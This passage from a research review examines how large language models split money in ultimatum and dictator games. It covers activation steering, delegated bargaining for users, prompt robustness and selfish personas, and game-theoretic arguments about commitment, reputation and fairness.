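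This is evidence that a single model can defend other people's shares and neglect its own, and it is stronger than the evidence from comparing models. However, the two offences were not equal, because one player withheld a gift and the other took points. The pattern also does not hold for every model, since Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 punished in at least 90 runs of each game.

### Finding the split inside a model

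In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, as it played the dictator game. A model's answers alone can't show how it reaches them. They asked how much of $100 it would give to another player and allowed only a whole number as the answer. They then took the ten most likely next words, kept the valid amounts, and averaged them by probability, rather than collecting many replies.

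The first test used two prompts that differed in one word, telling the model that it was either a generous or a selfish decision maker. The model gave 49.1% under the generous prompt, 22.1% under the selfish one and 46.4% under a neutral one. Without any instruction, then, this model behaves almost as it does when told to be generous.

#### From a difference in prompts to a set of features

While a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents the text as a long list of numbers, which one can treat as a vector. Zhang and colleagues took this vector h at the end of each prompt and subtracted one from the other:

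δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

The individual numbers in δ mean little because a model mixes many ideas in the same numbers. A sparse autoencoder helps separate these ideas. This second, smaller network learns to rebuild each vector from a few items in a dictionary of directions, called features. Many features respond to something a person can recognise, such as words about splitting things. The dictionaries for the model's 32 layers hold more than 8 million features in total.

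To find the relevant ones, the researchers scored each feature by how far δ points along its direction d:

A = δ · d

Features linked to the generous prompt have high positive scores, and those linked to the selfish prompt have strongly negative ones. They repeated the scoring for eight variations, with different sums and with synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic". From the features that had strong scores of the same sign every time, they took the 2,048 strongest.

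The researchers also tried to interpret these features. Of the features whose favoured words matched a list about strategy, 67% concerned self-interest, with words such as "zero" and "minimal", and 33% concerned fairness, with words such as "split" and "equal". These percentages deserve little weight because the researchers wrote the lists by hand, with 23 words for self-interest and 17 for fairness, and one general word such as "small" or "part" was enough for a match.

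#### Swapping and steering

To test whether the selected features influence generous answers or only accompany them, the researchers ran the model on the selfish prompt but replaced the activity of those features with the values recorded under the generous prompt. The model gave much more. The reverse swap made it give less under the generous prompt.

Most of the effect came from 328 of the 2,048 features, which were more active on multi-step problems, such as school mathematics, than on quick judgements, such as whether a film review is positive. The researchers labelled another 327 as quick because they showed the opposite pattern, and left the rest unclassified. Under the generous prompt, swapping the multi-step features cut giving by 10.3 points, compared with 1.0 for the quick features and 0.6 for an equal number of random unclassified ones. The two prompts differ by 27 points in total,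 so the multi-step features account for more than a third of the gap.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues combined the 655 classified features into a single vector f in each layer. Each feature contributes its direction, weighted by how much more active it was under the generous prompt. While the model answered the neutral prompt, they added a multiple of this vector to its internal state:

h′ = h + αf

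A positive α pushed the dictator's gift towards half, and a negative one pushed it towards nothing. The same vector was then applied unchanged to other games, including the trust game, in which a player sends money that triples on the way and the recipient may return some of it. The share sent rose from 16.4% to 43.2% with α = 1 and fell to 2.8% with α = −1.

The same vector also worked in both roles of the ultimatum game. Pushing towards generosity raised the model's offers as proposer and its minimum acceptable offer as responder, and pushing towards selfishness lowered both. Generosity and firmness partly share a mechanism, at least in this language model, even though the two traits don't always go together across models. The Fehr-Schmidt model allows for this because it treats guilt and envy as separate parameters, and a person can have more of both than others do.

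Alternatively, the vector may simply favour answers near 50 whenever the model divides 100 dollars. That would raise both low offers and low minimum acceptable offers without any concern for fairness. Zhang and colleagues found that steering barely changed the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so the vector doesn't change numerical answers in general. But the puzzles have small answers and don't involve dividing anything, so they can't rule out a bias towards 50.

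The experiment also does not show where the features came from. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has been through post-training, so its features could come from human text, from post-training, or from text with post-training making them more active by default. Running the same procedure on the base version, which Meta also publishes, would help separate these possibilities. Changing the features changes the split, but this does not prove that they produce the 46.4% the model gives without intervention. Switching them off under the neutral prompt would test this.

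### Is it altruistic to accept a low offer?

In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) steered a larger model from the same family, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and defined altruism in the opposite way. The model acted only as responder, with offers between 10 and 100 tokens out of 100. Without intervention, it began to accept at about 30 tokens. When they told it to be altruistic, it accepted offers as low as 10.

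They compare the unprompted model with a perfectly rational person and call it slightly more altruistic. Compared with a purely self-interested responder, however, a threshold of 30 makes the model more demanding. The threshold is also well above the average minimum that Araujo and Uhlig got by asking the same model for a figure, which also suggests that the results depend heavily on the method.

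Fan and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state. They labelled every accepted offer "high altruism" and every rejected one "low altruism". They then added the probe's direction to the model's state, much as Zhang and colleagues added their vector, and aimed for thresholds between 30 and 60. A responder with a threshold of 60 would refuse an equal split, which no Fehr-Schmidt responder would do. The probe therefore seems to have captured a tendency to accept or reject offers more than an attitude to the other player's welfare.

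The researchers also shifted the threshold by putting six worked examples in the prompt. The threshold moved between about 10 and 40, depending on how many of the examples accepted the offer. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they did not have the model make offers, so it is unknown whether their direction would also have made the model's offers more or less generous.

The features most active while the model considered an offer included some that an automatic labeller had described as concerning payoff structures in social contexts and game theory. A feature for descriptions of research experiments ranked lower. This supports the idea that the model treats the prompt as a familiar kind of experiment, though a feature's activity doesn't show that it affected the decision.

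The two groups' results are compatible if "altruism" covers more than one trait. A responder who cares about the proposer's income accepts low offers, because rejecting them takes money from the proposer. This would explain why the altruistic persona lowered the acceptance threshold. A responder who cares about equal shares rejects low offers, which would explain why the vector that Zhang and colleagues derived from the dictator game raised the threshold. Both kinds of responder might give away half as dictator. Training a model to be "more altruistic" could therefore make it easier or harder to exploit in a negotiation, depending on which behaviour the training rewarded.

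## Do models still split evenly when they act for someone else or are told to be selfish?

When Zhang and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B that it was selfish, its gift as dictator fell by roughly half. Outside experiments, models usually get much longer instructions and often bargain on behalf of a person or firm. If a model split evenly only when playing for itself, that result would be of little use to the person or firm it bargains for.

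### Playing for itself and advising a person

In half of Araujo and Uhlig's prompts, the money belonged to a user who asked the model what to propose. This changed the large Llama's offers most. By their regression estimates for 10 dollars and an AI responder, it offered 91.6% when playing for itself and about 20% when advising a user. The offers it recommended to users shrank as a share of the sum as the sum grew, and averaged about 11% over the four sums. The table shows how many percentage points each change moved the offer for a given sum.

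| Model | When the model advises a person | When the other side is a person |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | −12.8 | +27.2 |
| Gemma 3 | no significant change | −23.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | −10.2 | +6.8 |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | −5.3 | +12.9 |
| Llama 3.3 (70 billion parameters) | −71.6 | no significant change |
| Mistral 7B | no significant change | +6.6 |

Four of the six models offered less when they advised a person, and four offered more when the other player was a person. Araujo and Uhlig suggest that the larger offers to people may reflect the well-known finding that people refuse low offers.

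In the abstract of a revised version, Araujo and Uhlig conclude that the very generous offers reflect the risk of refusal. That risk can't easily explain why the large Llama's offers changed when it proposed for a user instead of itself, because the other player can refuse in either case. The model also doesn't seem to protect users' money in general, since as responder it demanded less for a user than for itself.

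The wording of the prompts may also explain the difference. The prompts for advising a proposer begin by asking for help with "an economic problem", while those in which the model plays for itself do not. That phrase could push a model towards the textbook solution of offering almost nothing. The responder prompts don't contain it, which would fit the finding that models were no tougher for users than for themselves in that role. The experiment never varied the phrase separately, so this explanation is a guess.

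### DeepSeek in all four settings

These estimates treat the two roles as separate effects that add up, but the effects depend on each other. Araujo and Uhlig's fullest regression allows for this and explains 94% of the variation in DeepSeek's offers. With rounded coefficients, it is

offer = 54 − 16A − 44P − 4R + 16AP + 16AR + 43.4PR − 17.2APR

A is 0 when the sum is 10 dollars and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase, reaching 3 at 10,000 dollars. P is 1 if DeepSeek advises a person and 0 if it plays for itself. R is 1 if the responder is a person and 0 if it is an AI. For example, when DeepSeek advises a person who faces an AI, P is 1 and R is 0. The two remaining terms in A cancel and the formula gives 54 − 44 = 10, so the offer is 10% at every sum.

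| DeepSeek proposes for | Responder | Offer at $10 | Offer at $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Itself | AI | 54% | 6% |
| Itself | Person | 50% | 50% |
| A person | AI | 10% | 10% |
| A person | Person | 49% | 46% |

DeepSeek therefore offers about half whenever the other player is a person, whoever it plays for. It seems stingy as an adviser almost entirely because of its offers in games against an AI.

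DeepSeek may not have actually offered the 54% and 6% in the top row. Offers of 50% at the two smaller sums and 10% at the two larger ones would produce exactly this straight line. If DeepSeek made those offers, it was choosing between half and a tenth instead of adjusting its offer gradually.

DeepSeek's advice does badly when the responder is another copy of DeepSeek. As a responder to a person's offer, DeepSeek states a minimum of about 27% for $10 and 13% for $10,000, so it would refuse the 10% that it advises people to offer. Araujo and Uhlig estimate that a user who followed the advice would lose all of the attainable payoff. The same offer to GPT-5 mini, which accepts almost anything, would leave the user with 90% of the money. Against a person who accepts 25% or more, following DeepSeek's advice loses about 31% of the attainable payoff, because it advises offering half when a quarter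 would be enough.

The same kind of regression implies that Gemma advises a user facing an AI to offer almost nothing out of $10 but about 86% of $10,000.

### What survives a neutral rewording

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) tested whether even splits in the dictator game also depend on smaller changes to the prompt. They used eight models from eight companies, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3 Haiku. They wrote ten neutral versions of the instructions and ran each ten times. They then varied the sum, the unit (including currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice) and the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer or operator places before the user's message. Each model answered in free text and then converted its own answer into numbers, which could have introduced errors.

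Most models' typical answer was still half, whatever the system prompt, sum or unit. DeepSeek and Claude hardly moved from half in any setting. When models did depart from half, they were more likely to give away the larger share than to keep it. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, but Qwen2.5-7B kept more for itself more often than the others did.

Gemini varied much more. It gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than "Bitcoin", and it became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

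Short system prompts, such as one telling the model it is a helpful assistant, had little effect on most models. Einwiller and colleagues also tested four longer prompts from the commercial chatbots of DeepSeek, Anthropic, xAI and Google. The DeepSeek and xAI prompts made several models markedly more generous, including Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini, while Anthropic's had no significant effect. The paper is inconsistent about Llama, listing it both among the models these prompts shifted and among those that barely responded.

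Companies write such long system prompts for general conversation, so a company could change how its model divides money without meaning to. In these tests, the prompts mostly moved models from an even split towards larger gifts. The experiment shows that the even split is stable in ordinary use, but it didn't test whether the split holds when a model is told to be selfish, because none of the variations asked a model to favour itself or a client.

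### Giving the model a selfish character

Several researchers have given models characters such as "greedy" or "fair" in the ultimatum game. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, instead wrote five characters based on the Dark Factor of Personality, a psychological measure of how far someone pursues their own interests at other people's expense. The character at the lowest level puts fairness and cooperation before personal gain, while the one at the highest level "ruthlessly" pursues its own interests and may enjoy other people's suffering.

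The experiment tested 17 open-weight models with 1 to 20 billion parameters. A proposer with 40 euros could either split it equally or keep 32 and offer 8. A responder was offered 8 euros, or 20%, and accepted or refused. The design copied a study by Hilbig and Thielmann in which 4,166 people played the same game and completed the personality measure.

As proposers, the models chose the even split 91% of the time at the lowest level, 77% at the next, 42% in the middle and 17% at the highest. People's choices also became less fair, but less sharply, from 90% to 34%. All 17 models moved in the same direction, though by very different amounts.

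Ferraz and colleagues also ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with 200 answers per model in each role. Both models always chose the even split at the two lowest levels and never at the other three. The middle level describes someone who balances their own interests with those of others, which is compatible with an equal split. For these two models, a fairly mild change in the description was enough to eliminate even splits.

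#### The same characters as responders

The characters had much less effect on acceptance. On average, the models accepted the 8 euros 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest. GPT-5.1 accepted every time. Among people, acceptance fell by 76 percentage points from the lowest score level to the highest. Ferraz and colleagues sometimes describe the human result the other way round, but their figures show this drop.

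The character accounted for 37% of the variation in the open models' offers but only 4% in their acceptances. The choice of model accounted for 42% of the variation in acceptances. Five models accepted offers at every level, while an uncensored version of Llama 2 accepted only a fifth of the time.

The models did take the character into account. As the level rose, their stated reasons included the word "fairness" much less often and words about gain more often. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the prompts changed what the models wrote as responders but not what they did.

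The characters may not imply a clear answer for a responder. A ruthless responder might take the 8 euros for the money, or refuse out of spite. One who values both fairness and cooperation has a reason to refuse and a reason to accept. So instructions might still be able to make a model firmer, despite the weak effect.

In a second set of prompts, Ferraz and colleagues told five of the models what each character would think of the offer. The fair character felt compelled to punish greed even if it meant losing money, and the ruthless one saw 8 euros as better than nothing. The correlation between selfishness and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46, so fair characters now refused more often than selfish ones. This wording nearly dictates the answer, but it shows that these models can be firm when the prompt spells out what firmness means.

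*When Artificial Minds Negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2025), the working-paper version of the study, attributes the patterns to the prompts and not to genuine motives. A person can also play a selfish role, so the change in offers doesn't prove that a model has no tendency of its own. It does mean that a principal can override any such tendency with a sentence or two of instructions.

### What people expect of a model acting for them

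A principal may also care what other people think of the model's behaviour. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States to rate how socially appropriate various decisions were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common rating, so the answers reflect what people believe others find appropriate. The ratings run from −1 to 1.

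In the first experiment, 1,153 British participants rated how appropriate each way of dividing 10 pounds was in a dictator game. Half were told that a person made the decision, and the other half that a person had delegated it to a language model. Both groups rated the equal split as the most appropriate. But participants rated every gift from nothing to 7 pounds as less appropriate when the model chose it than when a person did.

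Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this mainly as a norm against stingy models, because the penalty was larger on average for gifts below half than for gifts above half. However, the model's equal split also scored 0.20 lower than a person's, about the same gap as for a gift of 3 or 4 pounds. Part of the penalty therefore seems to be for letting a model decide, regardless of how much it gives.

In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was for the responder to refuse each possible offer. They rated a refusal by a model acting for someone about as appropriate as a refusal by a person, whatever the size of the offer. They rated a person's refusal of a low offer no more appropriate when the offer came from a model than when it came from another person. But they rated refusing 6 or more out of 10 as more appropriate when the offer came from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou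 suggest that people object when a model is so generous that it is unfair to the person it acts for. The ratings can't rule out that people also distrust a surprisingly good offer from a machine.

People may not do what they say is appropriate. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an experiment by Dvorak and colleagues in which participants raised their minimum acceptable offers when a language model was proposing. People may therefore reject low offers from a model more often than the same offers from a person.

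### Fair, profitable or both

For a principal who wants only money, whether the selfish character earns more than an even split depends on how likely responders are to accept a low offer, which an instruction to be ruthless doesn't specify. In the game that Ferraz and colleagues used, proposing to keep 32 euros earns more on average than a certain 20 if more than 62.5% of responders accept. About 81% of the people in the human study did, so the unfair offer would have earned almost 26 euros on average. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, only 30% would accept a fifth of the money, so the same offer would earn 9.60 euros on average.

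Someone who wants a model to make fair offers for them can't rely on its default, since DeepSeek advised offering a tenth to an AI and half to a person. Insisting on fair offers may cost little. In the Fehr-Schmidt population, an even split of 100 dollars earns 10 dollars less on average than the most profitable offer.

Offering half and refusing low offers would fit the norms that Niszczota and Antoniou measured, treat the other side fairly, and protect the principal from bad deals. A general instruction to be fair or tough may change only what a model offers, because the characters changed models' offers much more reliably than their acceptances. The principal would do better to state both the share to offer and the lowest share to accept. Ferraz and colleagues' results with explicit prompts suggest that models would follow such an instruction, but they tested only five open-weight models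 and a single low offer.

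## How can readiness to reject a low offer raise a bargainer's share?

A principal who tells a model to refuse anything under 40% gives up money every time a lower offer arrives, because a refusal pays nothing. The instruction can still increase the principal's earnings if proposers know about it in advance and raise their offers to avoid a refusal. Game theorists call this a commitment. The responder gains by ruling out accepting a low offer, which she would otherwise want to do once it arrived.

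### The commitment argument

In the classic statement of this idea, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up the freedom to concede, as long as the other side knows this. Robert Frank, in *Passions within Reason* (1988), argued that emotions can have the same effect without a contract. People who get angry enough at an unfair offer will refuse it even at a loss to themselves, and others who recognise that temper will offer them more.

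Suppose a responder refuses every offer below a share q of the money, and the proposer knows this and wants only money. An offer below q earns him nothing, and an offer above q leaves him less than 1 − q, so he offers exactly q. With 100 dollars to divide and q = 40%, the responder gets 40 dollars. If the proposer knew that she would accept any positive offer, he would offer 1 dollar. When her commitment works, she never has to refuse an offer, so she loses no money by making it.

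The result depends on several conditions:

- The proposer prefers a smaller profit to none.
- The responder really would refuse an offer below q.
- The proposer learns the threshold before making the offer.
- The proposer is still free to change the offer.
- The proposer has nobody else to deal with.

By this argument, a responder can get more than half. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, describes a responder that refuses anything below 9 dollars out of 10. A proposer who predicts this and takes the best deal available offers 9. Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, point out that when the proposer knows the threshold perfectly, the responder is in effect making the offer. Envy is a weaker commitment because, in the Fehr-Schmidt model, it never makes a responder refuse half.

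#### Sending someone else to refuse

A person who would rather have 20 dollars than nothing can't easily convince anyone that she would refuse 20. But she can send an agent who earns a bonus for any deal worth at least 40 dollars and owes a penalty for anything less. The agent would lose money by accepting 20, so a proposer who has read the contract offers 40.

Fershtman, Judd and Kalai analysed delegation of this kind in *Observable Contracts* (1991), and Fershtman and Gneezy later studied delegates in an ultimatum experiment (2001). The proposer must be able to see the contract, or he has no reason to raise his offer. Even a visible contract can fail if the principal can rewrite it. Once an offer of 20 arrives, the principal and the agent would both gain by cancelling the contract and sharing the 20, and a proposer who expects this will ignore the contract.

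A language model that bargains for a user is a delegate in this sense. A minimum acceptable offer in its prompt is a contract that the other side usually can't read and that the user can change at any time. A threshold learned in training would be harder for the user to change. It would also be easier for others to discover, because anyone could bargain with the same model repeatedly and see what it refuses.

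### Why envy protects a bargainer and guilt does not

Guilt gives a responder no reason to refuse a low offer, since accepting it would not put her ahead. A proposer who knows that she has strong guilt and no envy therefore offers 1 dollar out of 100. When a responder is paid for refusing, as in Bin Tareaf's variant of the game, guilt lowers the smallest offer she will accept, because refusing would put her ahead of the proposer. A proposer with strong guilt also loses money, because he offers half even to a responder who would have accepted 1 dollar.

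Researchers use evolutionary models of bargaining to study which preferences spread when players with different preferences earn different amounts. In Huck and Oechssler's (1998) *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations*, the vengeful players feel envy without guilt, in that they want fair treatment but have no wish to treat others fairly. Berninghaus, Korth and Napel (2007), in *Reciprocity*, modelled a population that plays both ultimatum and dictator games and can't switch preferences between them. The population evolved a strong taste for reciprocity, meaning returning kind or unkind treatment, but little interest in equality for its own sake, which makes sense because a dictator who cares about equality gives money away and gets nothing back.

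GPT-4o has nearly the opposite profile. It splits evenly as dictator and accepts as little as 1 dollar as responder, so a proposer who knew this would have no reason to offer it more.

### What if few proposers know the threshold?

Güth and Yaari introduced the evolutionary approach that Huck and Oechssler use in 1992. Güth and Yaari's model assumes that players can recognise each other's preferences, and in it players who refuse small offers and make fairly large ones can outcompete selfish players. According to a review by Torsell, in *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, this result depends crucially on recognition. Torsell also reports that in a related bargaining game studied by Kim and Lee (2023), a dislike of inequality evolved when players knew their partner's type, but did not reliably evolve when they were uncertain of it.

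Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition a commitment needs. Let a share p of proposers see the responder's threshold q and respond to it. The others offer d, which is below q, to everyone. A responder who refuses anything below q earns q from the proposers who see the threshold and nothing from the rest, or pq on average. A responder who accepts anything gets next to nothing from the proposers who can see this and d from the rest, or (1 − p)d on average. Committing pays when

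pq > (1 − p)d, which rearranges to p > d / (q + d)

With a threshold of q = 40% and an uninformed offer of d = 10%, the responder gains from the threshold if more than 20% of proposers see it. If uninformed proposers offer 30% instead, more than 43% must see it. A firm threshold costs more when the usual offer is higher, because each refusal gives up more money.

Instead of accepting anything or holding out for 40%, a responder could set her threshold exactly at the usual offer, d. She would then accept every uninformed offer and also get d from the proposers who know her threshold, so she earns d whatever share of proposers know it. A threshold of 40% earns more only if pq > d, which requires more than 25% of proposers to know it when the usual offer is 10%, and more than 75% when it is 30%. A bargainer who knows the usual offer can refuse anything worse without lowering her expected earnings,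 but demanding much more raises them only if many proposers know her threshold.

Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, varied the chance that players can see each other's preferences. They found that when nobody can see them, evolution leads only to outcomes that would also be Nash equilibria among players who care about material gain alone. Even splits in the ultimatum game can meet this condition. If every responder would refuse less than half and every proposer offers half, nobody gains by changing plans, because a lower offer would be refused and responders never have to refuse one. A population still needs some way to reach that outcome, though.

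#### Firmness in small groups

Huck and Oechssler found one way that readiness to reject a low offer can raise a bargainer's share. In their model, players know how many people in the population are vengeful but not which ones. Each player meets every other player twice, once as proposer and once as responder. A proposer can offer only half or the smallest unit. Selfish responders accept either offer, but vengeful ones refuse the smallest unit. The type that earns more money grows as a share of the population.

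Suppose ten players, eight selfish and two vengeful, play games in which the proposer divides 100 dollars and must offer at least 1 dollar. Most responders are selfish, so every proposer does best by offering 1 dollar.

| Player | Earned as proposer | Earned as responder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 7 × 99 = 693 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 702 |
| Vengeful | 8 × 99 = 792 | 0 | 792 |

Vengeful players earn more than selfish ones even though they refuse 1-dollar offers. A vengeful proposer meets all eight selfish responders, while a selfish proposer meets only seven because he can't play against himself. Each refusal costs the responder 1 dollar and the proposer 99. The vengeful type therefore spreads until it makes up about half the population. An offer of 1 dollar then fails so often that all proposers switch to an even split, and everyone earns the same.

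The advantage disappears when the population or the low offer is too large. In the example, both types earn 720 if the low offer is 10 dollars instead of 1. The advantage requires a population of fewer than 100 when the low offer is 1%, and fewer than 10 when it is 10%. Huck and Oechssler extend the result to populations of any size by dividing them into groups that split when they grow too big. If every group stays below the limit, fair offers prevail almost all the time in the long run.

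This may help to explain why people dislike unfair offers, but it doesn't give a principal a reason to be firm. If one of the two vengeful players became selfish, he would earn 792 dollars as proposer and 9 as responder, or 801 in total, which is 9 more than he earns when he refuses low offers. His refusals helped his type to spread only because they cost each of the others 99 dollars, and a principal who wants money doesn't gain from a stranger's loss.

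### When a commitment fails

If the responder refuses anything under 60% and the proposer has committed to offering at most 50%, both get nothing. Envious responders avoid this particular deadlock, but programs that can demand any share don't. Yudkowsky imagines two programs that can predict each other and rewrite themselves. The proposer would be foolish to offer 9 dollars just because the responder had rewritten itself to accept nothing less, since if that worked, every responder would do the same. Neither side has an obvious claim to have committed first.

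A proposer who commits first can make the responder's threshold useless. In Yudkowsky's example, the only seller of a used car in town values it at $5,000, and the only buyer values it at $8,000. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller can take $300 of the $3,000 gain or get nothing. A company whose software makes the same offer to everyone is in the buyer's position. Such proposers belong to the share 1 − p in the calculation above, because they would not respond to a threshold even if they could see it.

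Competition among responders also makes a threshold less effective. Suppose a proposer makes one offer that any of several responders can accept. In the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, a single responder accepts an offer of 1 dollar only 30% of the time. With four responders, at least one accepts it 76% of the time, and the proposer earns about 75 dollars on average, more than they would with any higher offer.

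Envy gives a responder less reason to refuse a low offer when other responders can accept it. If she refuses and somebody else takes the dollar, the proposer still keeps 99. Her refusal doesn't reduce the inequality she dislikes, so she may as well compete for the dollar. An agent with a fixed instruction to reject low offers would still refuse, but it would lose the deal to someone willing to accept less.

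### Refusing at random

A strict threshold also does badly when people honestly disagree about what is fair. Someone who refuses everything below 50% gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely thinks 49% is right. But always accepting 49% gives proposers a reason to offer 49% instead of 50%.

Yudkowsky's 2013 post, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, suggests that an agent should accept a bargain it considers unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. In one example, two players can get 12 points each by cooperating throughout and 8 each if they never cooperate. A player who thinks 12 each is fair shouldn't accept 11 while the other gets 13, because that rewards the other for claiming more. Accepting 10 while the other gets 11 is safe, since the other would have earned more by agreeing to 12 each. *Cooperative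 Oracles* (2017) formalized this idea by giving each player a set of outcomes that it considers fair.

In the ultimatum game an accepted offer always divides the whole sum, so a responder can't choose a smaller bargain directly. She can do so on average by refusing some of the time, and Yudkowsky's 2016 page gives a formula for this. Suppose she considers half fair and the proposer offers a smaller share s. If she accepts with probability a, he earns a(1 − s) on average. To keep this below one half, she needs

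a < 1 / (2(1 − s))

For an offer of 20%, the limit on the responder's acceptance rate is 0.5/0.8 = 62.5%. If she accepts such offers slightly less often than that, the proposer earns just under 50 dollars out of 100 on average, so he would do better to offer half.

| Offer | Accept slightly less often than | Responder's average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 83.3% | 33.3 |
| 30% | 71.4% | 21.4 |
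| 20% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 10% | 55.6% | 5.6 |

A responder who insisted on half would earn nothing from any of these offers. The acceptance rate has to stay a little below the limit, because at the limit the proposer would earn 50 dollars either way and have no reason to be fair. Yudkowsky does this by raising the limit to the power of 1.01. He also suggests that a proposer can use the same method against a responder who refuses anything below 9 dollars out of 10, by offering 9 dollars half the time and 1 dollar otherwise. The responder then averages 4.50 dollars, less than the 5 dollars she would get by accepting an even split.

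If a responder refuses low offers at random, a smaller share of proposers need to know her policy for it to benefit her. Under the same rule, the responder who wants 40% accepts a lower offer s with a probability just under 0.6/(1 − s), which is 67% for an offer of 10% and 86% for an offer of 30%. The table shows the required share of proposers.

| Policy | Compared with | Usual offer 10% | Usual offer 30% |
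|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything below 40% | Accepting anything | 20% | 43% |
| Refuse lower offers at random | Accepting anything | 8% | 10% |
| Refuse everything below 40% | Refusing only below the usual offer | 25% | 75% |
| Refuse lower offers at random | Refusing only below the usual offer | 10% | 30% |

#### Limits of the random policy

Refusing at random still requires commitment. Once offered 20%, a responder earns more by accepting than by refusing 37.5% of the time, so the policy works only if proposers expect the responder to stick to it. It is also harder to observe than a fixed threshold, because proposers can learn something about a strict responder from one refusal of 1 dollar, but they need a long record or access to the responder's program to check a 62.5% acceptance rate.

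Responders who accept everything make the policy less effective. Suppose 30% of responders accept any offer and the proposer can't tell them from the others. To make a 20% offer less profitable than an even split, the others would have to accept it no more than 46% of the time, instead of the 62.5% that would be enough if nobody accepted everything. If more than 62.5% of responders accept everything, the low offer beats an even split even when all the others refuse. In data Yudkowsky quotes, people accepted 2 dollars out of 10 only 27% of the time, which is less often than his formula recommends. He uses a similar argument to suggest that refusing this often may make sense when some people are easy to exploit.

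The formula also needs a starting point that both sides can recognise as fair. When equal players split a sum of cash, half each is the obvious choice. The 2013 post assumes that a general method for finding such a point exists, but doesn't provide one.

### Reputation

Nowak and colleagues modelled how proposers might come to know a responder's threshold. In their simplest version, offers are either high or low, and each player has a fixed strategy in each role. The table applies their payoff formulas to a split of 100 dollars, with a high offer of 40 and a low offer of 10. It shows what each row player earns from playing each column player twice, once in each role.

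| | Against stingy and soft | Against generous and soft | Against generous and firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stingy and soft: offers 10, accepts 10 | 100 | 130 | 40 |
| Generous and soft: offers 40, accepts 10 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| Generous and firm: offers 40, refuses 10 | 60 | 100 | 100 |

Among generous players, firm and soft ones earn the same because nobody makes a low offer, so the mix of the two can drift by chance. Once enough generous players are soft, stingy players spread, since they earn 130 dollars from each soft player they meet. In the model, this always ends with a population of stingy and soft players, which is the textbook solution.

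Nowak and colleagues then let generous proposers sometimes learn that a responder accepts low offers, and offer that responder less. As a result, generous players who reject low offers earn more than generous players who accept them. The population can still end up entirely stingy or entirely fair, depending on where it starts, but more starting points lead to the fair outcome.

They also simulated 100 players who could choose any offer and any threshold. Other players learned about some of the accepted deals, and a proposer offered either his usual amount or the lowest amount he knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller. When no information spread, offers and thresholds settled near zero. As more players learned about each deal, both rose towards half, and this did not require any two players to meet more than once.

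The model's even split depends partly on Nowak and colleagues' assumption that a player's offer and threshold never add up to more than the total. Without this assumption, they note, perfect information would lead proposers to offer almost everything.

A responder who refuses at random would also do badly in the simulation. She would eventually accept an offer of 20%, and every proposer who heard about it would offer her no more than that. Refusing at random would protect her only if proposers also heard about her refusals or knew her rule. Where people share only accepted deals, it is safer to refuse every offer below a fixed threshold.

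### Fair AI proposers and fair AI responders

The studies above let every player take both roles. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) separates the roles, as with employers and job applicants. Its model has 100 human proposers and 100 human responders. Proposers offer 50% or 10%, and responders accept either any offer or only 50%. People tend to copy others in the same role who earn more. The model also includes AI agents, which people can copy too. These agents follow simple, fixed rules and are not language models.

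AI responders that refused low offers made both human proposers and human responders fair. AI proposers that always offered half could at best make the human proposers fair. When people copied higher earners very consistently, the AI proposers had no effect on either group.

A proposer who offers half of 100 dollars always keeps 50, and one who offers 10 keeps 90 if the responder accepts. Offering 10 earns less on average than offering half once more than four in nine responders refuse it, so each AI responder that refuses low offers makes them less attractive. A fair AI proposer gives people no reason to refuse low offers, because it gives every responder 50 dollars. People who accept low offers also collect 10 dollars from each stingy human proposer, so they never earn less than people who refuse.

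The number of AI responders required ranged from one, when people paid little attention to earnings, to about 58, more than a third of all responders, when people copied higher earners very consistently. AI proposers could replace some of these responders, although proposers alone had no effect. For example, 20 AI responders and 38 AI proposers were enough.

Song and colleagues also tested AI proposers that know each responder's threshold and offer 50% to firm responders and 10% to soft ones. When people copied higher earners most consistently, about eight of these were enough. They reward firmness, as the proposers who see the threshold do in the commitment argument. If the human proposers are all stingy, firm responders earn more than soft ones once more than a fifth of all proposers can tell them apart. But the AI proposers also give only 10% to anyone who would accept it, and Song and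 colleagues assumed that they never misjudge a responder. The results were also less robust than with fixed AI agents. Both groups became fair in about half of the settings tested, compared with 88% for the fixed agents, although the 88% includes settings with both kinds of fixed agent.

In this model, when a principal deploys a firm AI responder, most of the benefit goes to others. The firm agent earns less than a soft one while low offers are common, and the same once offers have risen. If proposers can't tell responders apart, firmness raises what responders get as a group but never gives the firm ones an advantage.

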